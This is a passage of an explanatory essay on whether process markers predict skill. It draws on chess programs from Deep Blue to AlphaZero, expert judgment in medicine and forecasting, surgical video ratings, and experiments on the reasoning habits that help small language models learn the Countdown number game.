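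Unlike the studies of designers, this one followed the same people as they improved. Planning depth and rating rose together, but van Opheusden and colleagues did not test whether players who planned deeply at first gained more later. In a separate experiment, people allowed 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than people allowed five, but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

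### Selective and exhaustive search

Early researchers had good reason to think that a strong program would have to be selective, as people are. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the number of continuations soon becomes enormous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed selective search in 1950. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that considered moves because they served goals such as controlling the centre. In an epilogue written in 1963, de Groot called the programs of the day poor players. He argued that the crucial way to improve them was to simulate how a person's understanding of a position develops during thought, and he doubted that anyone could build a program of master strength.

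A selective program explores only a few plausible moves. An exhaustive one goes through every legal move, every reply to it and so on, down to a chosen depth. It gives each final position a score, for instance by adding up the value of the pieces. It then works backwards, assuming it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

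Full minimax is slow, but alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of the work and still find a move with the same score. Suppose the program has established that one move leaves it a pawn ahead against the best defence. It then examines a second move and finds that the first reply wins the program's queen for nothing. The opponent can do at least that much damage, so the second move must be worse than the first, and the program can skip the remaining replies. With 35 moves per turn, a search eight half-moves deep has 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. If the program always examines the best moves first, pruning reduces these to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million.

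Unlike selective search, which discards moves that look bad, alpha-beta pruning discards only lines that cannot change the decision. In de Groot's position, a deep enough exhaustive search would automatically have considered exchanging the bishop, a move that many of the weaker players missed because they searched selectively.

### Deep Blue

Progress was quick once computers became fast enough. By 1967, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, a program called Mac Hack Six was better than most casual players. In 1988 Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions per second, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu (1999), one of its designers, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that he originally wanted to see what would happen if he made an earlier type of chess machine a thousand times faster. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue,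 used 480 custom chips and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions per second and Kasparov's at two.

An evaluator who scored chess players by how closely their search resembled a grandmaster's would have misjudged their strength. De Groot's experts, who missed the win, would have scored almost as well as his grandmasters. The 1958 program would have scored higher than Deep Blue, and Deep Blue would have scored lower than any club player who considered a handful of moves and looked a few turns ahead.

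Deep Blue relied on a good deal of human chess knowledge as well as speed, even though it did not search as people do. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), credit its success partly to a complex method of scoring positions, a database of grandmaster games and "search extensions", which followed some lines further than others. By then programmers had also adopted iterative deepening, in which a program repeats its search at increasing depth. De Groot had recommended something that sounds similar, because his players often came back to the same move and analysed it more deeply. But they did so because their idea of the problem had changed, whereas a program uses the earlier searches mainly to decide which moves to examine first.

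### AlphaZero

Twenty years later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The program started from random play and was given only the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues call its more selective search arguably more "human-like".

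AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result. The search spends most of its effort on moves that the network considers likely or promising. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, and π is the share of the search that each move received. The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result, and the second penalises the network for failing to predict which moves the search would favour. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The network thus learns to produce immediately what the search had to calculate. Chase and Simon gave a similar account of chess masters, who after years of practice recognise at once what they used to reason out slowly.

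AlphaZero also came to resemble human players in a way nobody had designed. Without seeing any human games, it discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played each of them often during training. This resemblance resulted from its growing skill.

This restores only part of the case for resemblance. AlphaZero examined 1/2,500 as many positions per second as Deep Blue, but 40,000 times as many as Schaeffer estimated for Kasparov. The number of positions is also a poor guide to a program's skill, because it depends mainly on the hardware and the search procedure. An untrained AlphaZero, playing almost at random, would examine about as many as the version that beat Stockfish. An evaluator who preferred the more selective player would have correctly chosen AlphaZero over Stockfish, but would have wrongly chosen almost any human over Deep Blue.

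### When skill does not look human

An evaluator who judges agents by their resemblance to human experts makes a false negative error when they mark down a skilled agent for working differently. Deep Blue used one of the least human methods and still played well enough to beat the world champion, which shows that this error can be very large, though not how common it is.

Chess is unusually favourable to methods that humans don't use. The rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program can try a move and take it back without consequence. An agent that negotiates a contract or changes a live database cannot explore millions of alternatives first. Language models also learn from human writing, so their methods probably start out closer to ours than Deep Blue's did. Judging them by their resemblance to human experts should therefore seriously underrate them less often. Some of their work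 does share the advantages of chess, however. A programming agent with reliable tests can try hundreds of repairs where a person would reason towards one. Agents that do office work by writing programs also depart from the usual human method.

Once a program could play well, people could correct any mistake about its skill by looking at its results, however strange its method. It was harder to forecast which approach would succeed from results alone in 1963, when every chess program was weak. De Groot advised imitating human thought, but the program that won in 1997 used a different approach. A forecaster could have learned more by running the same program at different speeds and measuring how much its play improved. Silver and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

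## When skilled-looking reasoning brings better results in medicine and forecasting, and when it does not

A chess player's results are usually enough to judge their skill. In medicine and political forecasting, results take longer to arrive and are less reliable evidence of skill, because a sound treatment can fail and a careless prediction can come true. The people who train or hire doctors and forecasters therefore pay more attention to how they work. Judging experts this way can mislead, and Camerer and Johnson (1991) asked "How can experts know so much and predict so badly?" in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*.

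### Experts who know more and predict no better

Camerer and Johnson wrote about people who predict a complicated outcome from a set of observable facts, such as which applicants will do well at university or which prisoners will reoffend. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their chapter, they defined an expert as anyone with experience making such predictions and some professional or social credentials. Unlike Vessey's definition in the debugging study, this one doesn't assume that experts work in any particular way or get good results.

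Camerer and Johnson concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals did no better than graduate students, though both beat novices. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. Statistical formulas were often more accurate than the experts.

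Yet experts do use information differently from a simple formula, which keeps the weight of each fact fixed from case to case. Judging by their think-aloud protocols, experts pick out a few facts, choose different ones for different cases, and seem to use less information than novices. The comparison with novices is in doubt, because *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that think-aloud studies typically show experts considering more cues than novices, and that researchers have not reached a consensus.

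Experts also tend to use configural rules, in which the importance of one fact depends on another. For example, a graduate admissions committee might consider only applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. A formula would weight the two and add them, so an outstanding test score could make up for an average of 2.9. Configural rules are easier to apply than a formula, because nobody has to work out the weights, and easier to build a story around. In Camerer and Johnson's example, a woman hallucinated a raven next to her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concluded that in her fantasy she would die or go away, like Poe's Lenore, and leave her husband alone. Configural rules are also flexible. Six facts form 15 pairs, which gives an expert many ways to explain an odd case. But a combination that explains one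 case may fail on others.

That psychologist's notes would show wide knowledge, attention to detail and a coherent argument, but none of these is a reason to expect an accurate prediction.

Experts are inconsistent, too. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct answers, and compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians evidently knew something about which test results mattered but did not weigh them the same way each time, so an accurate description of their usual method would have made them seem more accurate than they were.

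### When experience produces skill

Kahneman is known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but agreed on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

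Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Interviewers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political forecasters do too, because in a long study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but better bets pay off over time.

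Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he did not wash his hands and was infecting them himself.

The two conditions are better for classifying tasks than professions. In a review by Shanteau, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants showed expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

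The conditions also explain much of Camerer and Johnson's paradox. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of clinicians with formulas or other mechanical methods, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical methods did better in 63, the clinicians in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein note that these tasks were generally noisy or very complex. People have trouble noticing and consistently using weak cues in such tasks.

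Anyone who derives markers of skill from experts first has to check that the experts are good at the task. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars even if none of the predictions come true. An evaluator who compared experienced astrologers with beginners might find real differences in method, but those differences would not indicate forecasting ability.

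### Checklists and overall ratings of doctors

Doctors have reliable cues and useful feedback for many of their tasks, so medicine is a better place to look for markers that work. Medical schools often assess clinical skill with an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between stations, many with an actor playing a patient, and an examiner scores them at each. The examiner may tick off expected steps on a checklist, such as asking about sleep, appetite and alcohol, or give an overall rating of the candidate's performance.

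*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that more experienced doctors got higher overall ratings but not higher checklist scores. The usual explanation is that experienced doctors leave out steps they don't need. Suppose a patient complains of exhaustion and the doctor suspects depression within a minute. The doctor might then ask only the three questions most likely to prove that suspicion wrong. A student who doesn't yet suspect anything might ask all 20 questions on the checklist and, at one point per question, score 20 to the doctor's three.

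Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diseases by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman that supports this explanation. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from a complete and accurate list of the features visible in them, or from the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first made residents (doctors still in specialist training) more accurate, presumably because they would otherwise have missed some features. But it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. Their usual way of examining a photograph seems to have led them to the relevant features and past the irrelevant ones.

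The OSCE finding may not be general, however. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that it depends mainly on a study of just two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and the ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one. But all of these candidates were still in training. The two findings may both be right, because checklist scores could rise during a residency, as doctors learn what to ask, and stop rising later, as they learn what to leave out. Neither study establishes which kind of score better predicts how patients fare, because both judged the scores against training or experience.

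### Why students explain more than specialists

The length of doctors' written explanations can rise and fall in this way. In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) gave 120 people a 270-word description of a drug user with an infected heart valve. The participants were first-year health sciences students, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists. Each wrote a diagnosis and then explained the disease process behind the symptoms.

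Diagnoses became more accurate with expertise, but the medical students wrote the longest explanations. One fourth-year student wrote 42 propositions (simple statements linking two ideas) and tried to account for almost every symptom. The student also blamed a cat bite for the bacteria, but the credited answer in the scoring key was contaminated needles. A randomly selected internist with 11 years' experience wrote ten.

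Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that, with experience, doctors group detailed knowledge under broader concepts, a process they call encapsulation. When an internist thinks "septic condition", that phrase covers 26 propositions in the case description. Schmidt and Boshuizen also counted how many of 11 key ideas each explanation contained, and the number rose steadily with expertise. An evaluator could have ranked the groups correctly by counting those ideas, but only with a model answer that identified them. An evaluator who preferred full explanations would have ranked the students above the internists.

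Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found the same pattern when neurologists diagnosed heart and lung cases outside their specialty. The neurologists were faster and more accurate than sixth-year students, who again wrote fuller explanations. In the 1993 experiment, students also remembered more of the case than internists did when they had enough time to study it. But Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998), in *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, repeated the test with four cases and found that recall increased with expertise. They concluded that experts can easily represent a case in condensed or detailed form. A short explanation is therefore no better a sign of expertise than a long one.

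### Rating surgeons from video

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) compared surgeons' technique with what happened to their patients, whereas most of these studies compared a doctor's process with the doctor's experience or diagnoses. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. Average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues compared the ratings with results from an audited register of 10,343 patients, adjusting the complication rates for the patients' risks.

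| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients needing another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Patients readmitted to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

These differences are large, although each quarter contained only five surgeons. The review *Evolution of the digital operating room* reports that a 2020 study of 17 surgeons confirmed the finding. Another review, *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, describes a study of 61 operations to remove all or part of the stomach. In that study, low-rated technique multiplied the odds of a major problem soon after surgery by about 6.5. With so few operations, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 26.

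Because complications are rare, a rating might be informative well before a surgeon's own record is. Suppose one surgeon has a true complication rate of 5.2% and another 14.5%. After 20 operations each, the worse surgeon still has a 23% chance of having had no more complications than the better one. Ten colleagues might see the difference in a single video. Birkmeyer and colleagues compared surgeons with one another, so they did not test whether a surgeon's ratings change before the complication rate does.

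The same kind of rating failed to predict some other results. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a similar but easier operation. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group. Even an accurate rating of technique cannot forecast results if the operation is easy enough for most surgeons to do adequately. The University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success* describes a study of 3,631 patients in which the ratings also did not predict health or weight loss a year after a bypass.

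The top-rated surgeons in the sleeve gastrectomy study also performed more weight-loss operations, 240 a year compared with 105 for the bottom-rated. A hospital already knows how often its surgeons operate. To have incremental validity, the video ratings would have to predict complications better than the surgeons' operation counts and past complication rates do.

### Predicting forecasters' accuracy from their reasons

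Kahneman and Klein's pessimism is about long-term political forecasting. In forecasting tournaments, participants answer narrower questions, such as whether North Korea will launch a medium-range missile in the next three months, and organizers score the answers once the outcome is known. Some participants do consistently well, and two groups of researchers have tried to identify them from the reasons they give in writing for their forecasts.

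Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, analysed 55,099 predictions by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Because users choose their own questions, Zong and colleagues adjusted each score for how well others did on the same question.

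The 500 most accurate forecasters wrote longer justifications than the 500 least accurate, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They also made more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and referred more to the past. Zong and colleagues trained several programs to distinguish the two groups by their writing, and the programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

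In a further test, the programs saw only each new forecaster's first written justification. Of the 100 people ranked highest by the best program at this task, 67 were in the more accurate half of forecasters. When Zong and colleagues ranked people by the accuracy of their first prediction, 62 of the top 100 were in that half. The text was therefore at least as informative as the first result, and it was available earlier. This is a low standard, though, because one result reveals little about a forecaster. Zong and colleagues did not test whether the text still helps predict who will be accurate after ten or twenty results are known.

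Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for habits of thought as well as vocabulary. One habit was using comparison classes, or asking how often similar things have happened before. On the North Korean question, the forecaster who noted that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017 used a comparison class, while the one who wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention did not. Another habit was dialectical complexity, the extent to which a writer weighs opposing considerations instead of giving reasons for only one side. They used software to score both habits and compared the scores with accuracy in two sets of tournaments.

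| Feature of the written reasons | Correlation with accuracy, 485 paid online workers (2019) | Correlation with accuracy, 1,948 yearly records (2010–2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative wording | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. These effects are modest, but in both data sets the two habits of thought predicted accuracy better than text length did. The correlations may be higher in the second set partly because it included "superforecasters", whom the organisers had selected for past accuracy and placed in teams. Tentative wording was a less reliable sign of accuracy. It had almost no relation to accuracy in the second set, and training that made forecasters more accurate also made them sound less tentative.

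Zong and colleagues found that the same feature of reasoning can indicate skill when comparing people but lower accuracy when comparing one person's attempts. They also studied company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, adjusting for each analyst's usual accuracy, and found that the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled forecasters express more doubt in general, but that each person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. An evaluator who had learned from comparing people that doubt indicates skill would therefore be wrong to use it to pick out one person's best forecasts.

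In the fourth year of the earlier tournaments, the organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their written reasons followed the training guidelines. The first guideline was to use comparison classes. In the next table, a score of zero means average accuracy, and higher scores are better.

| Condition in year four | Average words per justification | Average accuracy score |
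|---|---|---|
| Working alone, trained | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, trained, judged on process | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| In teams, trained | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| In teams, trained, judged on process | 73.2 | 0.18 |

Forecasters judged on process wrote much more but were no more accurate. In an analysis of all four years, Karvetski and colleagues estimated that judging forecasters on process improved accuracy by 0.04 on this scale, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. Yet all three raised the comparison-class score by the same amount, after allowing for length. The software computes that score from words such as "average", "last" and "year", so a forecaster can raise it without choosing a sensible comparison. Forecasters could also tick a box to say they had used a comparison class, but these reports were even less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared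 with 0.33 for the software's score in the same year.

### What made some ratings work

Unlike most people who assess their own colleagues or students, Birkmeyer's raters did not know whose work they were judging, so a surgeon's reputation could not influence them. Vessey's managers, in contrast, knew their programmers and named the experts mainly by length of service. Knowing the result can distort a rating too, since it is easy to find fault with an operation after learning that the patient did badly.

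The raters also knew what good technique looked like. According to a 2014 letter in *The New England Journal of Medicine* about the study, surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and the finding might not hold for other types of surgery. If several methods work, raters may prefer the one they use themselves. An evaluator who marked Deep Blue down for searching exhaustively would have been doing the same.

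It matters less whether raters give an overall judgment or count things. The OSCE study favoured overall judgments, but a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, had the opposite result. Pathologists recorded individual features of patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features predicted survival. Counting also worked in a study of 175 videos of bowel surgery described in *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, where patients had more complications when raters had counted more errors. An OSCE candidate loses a point for skipping an unnecessary step, but a surgeon who skips one has not made an error. The pathologists' formula also had the advantage that its weights came from survival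 data rather than anyone's opinion of what a thorough examination should include.

Raters cannot tell from their own confidence whether their ratings are any good. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. The officer school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

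## Countdown and the reasoning habits that forecast which model would learn

Psychologists who want to know whether a way of working predicts later skill have to follow people for years, and they cannot give someone a single habit while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. Tracking later skill and changing one habit at a time are both easier with language models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two small models that were equally bad at the number game Countdown. The one that reasoned more like a skilled person gained far more from the same training. When the researchers taught the other model to reason that way, it caught up.

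### Four habits in a number game

In Countdown, a player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A player might start with 30 + 3 = 33 and 33 − 4 = 29, then find that no operation with the remaining 25 turns 29 into 32. Comparing a result with the target is verification, and abandoning the attempt to try something else is backtracking. The player might then notice that 32 is 8 × 4. Working back from the target like this is backward chaining, which counts as a skilled habit here, although in physics it is more typical of novices. The player now has to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3, and treating that as a separate step is subgoal setting. Since 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

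Subgoal setting is the closest to problem decomposition. Gandhi and colleagues chose these four habits because skilled human solvers use them and because they are easy to identify in a model's output. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the habits in each reasoning trace.

### Equal scores and unequal gains

The two models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each have about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes. Gandhi and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and each training step adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. The program gave one point for a correct answer, a bonus of 0.1 for a correct layout, and no credit for good reasoning.

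After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve markedly around step 30, when its answers also grew much longer.

This difference was visible in the models' reasoning before training, but not in their starting scores. Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts. Training therefore cannot reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

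This comparison alone is weak evidence because Qwen and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different text. Also, with only two models, anything Qwen had more of would seem to predict its success.

### Teaching Llama the habits

Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, attempt Countdown puzzles using particular habits and avoiding the others. They trained Llama to imitate 1,000 of these attempts, a step they call priming, and then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before. In a second experiment, they replaced the puzzle attempts with mathematical text from the web.

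| What Llama learned from first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler as long as real reasoning | About 30 to 35% |
| Attempts showing all four habits | Matched Qwen |
| Attempts showing all four habits but reaching wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
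| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

Adding the habits to Llama helped it learn, which suggests that they contributed to Qwen's success rather than merely accompanying the real cause, such as better arithmetic. The filler did not produce the same improvement, so longer answers were not enough. Examples with wrong answers did help, so Llama was not simply learning correct solutions. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Qwen with empty reasoning, it stopped using the habits and learned less well.

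The puzzle experiments lacked an important comparison with attempts that contain sensible reasoning about the puzzle but none of the habits. The experiment with mathematical text comes closer to that comparison. Another Qwen model rewrote both sets of text as questions, thoughts and answers, so learning from Qwen's writing can't explain why only one set helped. The habits are also rare in ordinary mathematical writing, according to a count of 200,000 documents. This may be why a model can train on a lot of mathematics without acquiring them.

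### Later experiments on the same game

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on Countdown for 250 steps and got almost the same result, a rise from near zero to about 58%. They also primed one version of Llama with conversations in which several characters work on a problem, and another with one voice solving the same problems correctly. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the first scored 40% and the second about 18%. This supports the view that the style of reasoning matters as well as its correctness, though the style that helped here was conversation, rather than the four habits themselves.

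In another experiment, Kim and colleagues strengthened an activity pattern in an eight-billion-parameter model, one associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy at Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four habits became more common. However, the researchers estimated statistically that the habits accounted for less than a quarter of the improvement.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, made the comparison missing from the puzzle experiments. They wrote programs to generate worked solutions to Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D puzzles with a chosen number of false starts, each followed by a return to the last sound step. In Arc 1D, the solver works out the rule that turns one row of numbers into another. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning for the three-billion-parameter models that had already been trained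 to follow instructions.

| False starts per example | Arc 1D: Qwen / Llama | Countdown: Qwen / Llama | Sudoku: Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% / 91.5% | 38.9% / 37.6% | 14.4% / 9.6% |
| One | 86.9% / 85.3% | 69.7% / 63.0% | 0.0% / 23.4% |
| Two (five in Sudoku) | 86.1% / 87.2% | 60.8% / 48.2% | 28.9% / 25.2% |
| Three (ten in Sudoku) | 84.8% / 82.6% | 32.4% / 44.4% | 0.0% / 26.9% |

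Qwen and Llama ended up fairly close on Countdown after training on worked solutions with no false starts or one. This suggests that much of the gap Gandhi and colleagues found came from how the two models reasoned at the start. Seeing only flawless solutions may even have held Qwen back, since it reached 47.9% when Cai and colleagues trained it without worked solutions. A 2026 model, Qwen3.5-2B, also did best on Countdown after examples with one false start.

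But more backtracking sometimes made results worse. On Countdown, examples with three false starts gave much worse results than examples with one, although they were about equally long. On Arc 1D, any false starts lowered the score. An evaluator who counted backtracking would need to know how much of it the task calls for. The Sudoku results are less reliable, because two of Qwen's four training runs ended with no puzzles solved.

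Cai and colleagues also confirmed that examples with wrong answers can be useful, but the reasoning had to be about the puzzle at hand. When they shuffled the examples so that each puzzle came with the reasoning for another, training almost completely failed, even though the examples still had the right layout and plenty of phrases about backtracking.

### Backtracking can lower scores and still help learning

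Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, challenged the idea that backtracking is generally useful. They trained very small models from scratch on Countdown. One learned from the full record of a systematic search, including its dead ends, and the other only from the correct path. Both got the same amount of computation. The first used it on one long attempt and the second on many short ones, where a single success was enough. The model that didn't backtrack solved more Countdown puzzles, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku, which needs a much longer chain of decisions.

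Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking model much more consistently. That model eventually solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, while the search procedure it had imitated solved only 57%. The other model became much better at succeeding on its first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones helped less. In Countdown, the habit therefore went with lower scores before reinforcement learning and larger gains from it, so someone who judged the marker only by whether it tracked current results would have discarded it.

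In harder subjects the habits may matter less. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics and science problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed very little to the new successes. This is probably because checking is easy in Countdown, where the model only has to compare two numbers, while a model that can't solve a geometry problem may not recognise a wrong solution either. When given detailed criticism from outside, the trained model corrected 55% of the problems it had repeatedly failed, compared with 7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

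### What happened to decomposition

Although Gandhi and colleagues write about four habits, most of their evidence concerns backtracking. Every set of puzzle attempts that taught Llama a habit included backtracking. Subgoal setting appeared only with backtracking or with all three other habits, so the experiments can't show whether a model that only divided problems into parts would have learned any better.

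When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when Llama had learned only backtracking and subgoal setting, subgoal setting survived. Backward chaining also survived when paired only with backtracking. Subgoal setting evidently did no great harm, but it seems to have been less useful than the alternatives.

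The game's small size may explain this. With four numbers, a player has six possible first pairs and four operations, which makes 24 first moves. The second move has 12 options and the third has four, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences in all. A model that keeps trying combinations and checking them can cover a fair part of these, much as chess programs succeeded by trying far more moves than a person would. A subgoal can save some of that work, but the model wastes effort if it picks a bad one, such as a number that the remaining figures can't make. Decomposition probably matters more in designing a large computer program, because nobody can try out a thousand complete versions. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ from task to task.

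Subgoal setting is also harder to count. Kim and colleagues compared a language model's counts of the four habits with a human rater's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. Some of the reported decline in decomposition could therefore come from how the counting model labeled the text. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the surprise pattern, part of the improvement seemed to come through subgoal setting and other habits, but not through backtracking.

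### Markers that fade as skill grows

Early in training, Qwen stated its checks in words, for example "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a change from explicit to implicit checking. A program that counted explicit checks would have recorded less verification in the better model. The decline in subgoal setting is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model may stop writing out subgoals because it no longer uses them or because it no longer needs to write them down.

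Medical specialists explained their diagnoses in fewer words than students did, and the model in Kim and colleagues' training run showed a similar pattern. Its shifts from one approach to another became more common until about step 160, then declined as it needed fewer of them. Qin and colleagues deliberately produced a related effect by removing one step of the search from the training examples. Their model had to work out that step silently, and it did better than the model that had learned to write everything down.

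Sometimes the marker remains but takes up less text. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, found that reinforcement learning left the number of reasoning steps in a 15-billion-parameter model about the same, while correct answers used about 35% less text per step. But their training penalised very long answers, so the shorter steps may reflect the penalty more than growing skill.

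A total can also hide a change in where a habit appears. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. The overall amount of backtracking stayed almost the same, but after training the model backtracked more on problems it could solve and less on those it could not. In a version trained by imitating worked solutions, failed attempts contained nearly twice as much backtracking as successful ones. Backtracking may therefore be a good sign when comparing two models but a bad one when comparing two attempts by the same model, as expressions of doubt were for forecasters.

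Some markers become more common during training. *SRPO* (2025), by a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned mathematics and programming. The team counted words such as "recheck", "wait" and "another way", and found little sign of checking at first but more as training went on. If these words are a fair measure, a model can learn a great deal without showing the habit much beforehand. But a word count is crude, and reinforcement learning may be able to build on a habit that appears in only one attempt in a hundred.

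### Qwen also improves when the rewards are random

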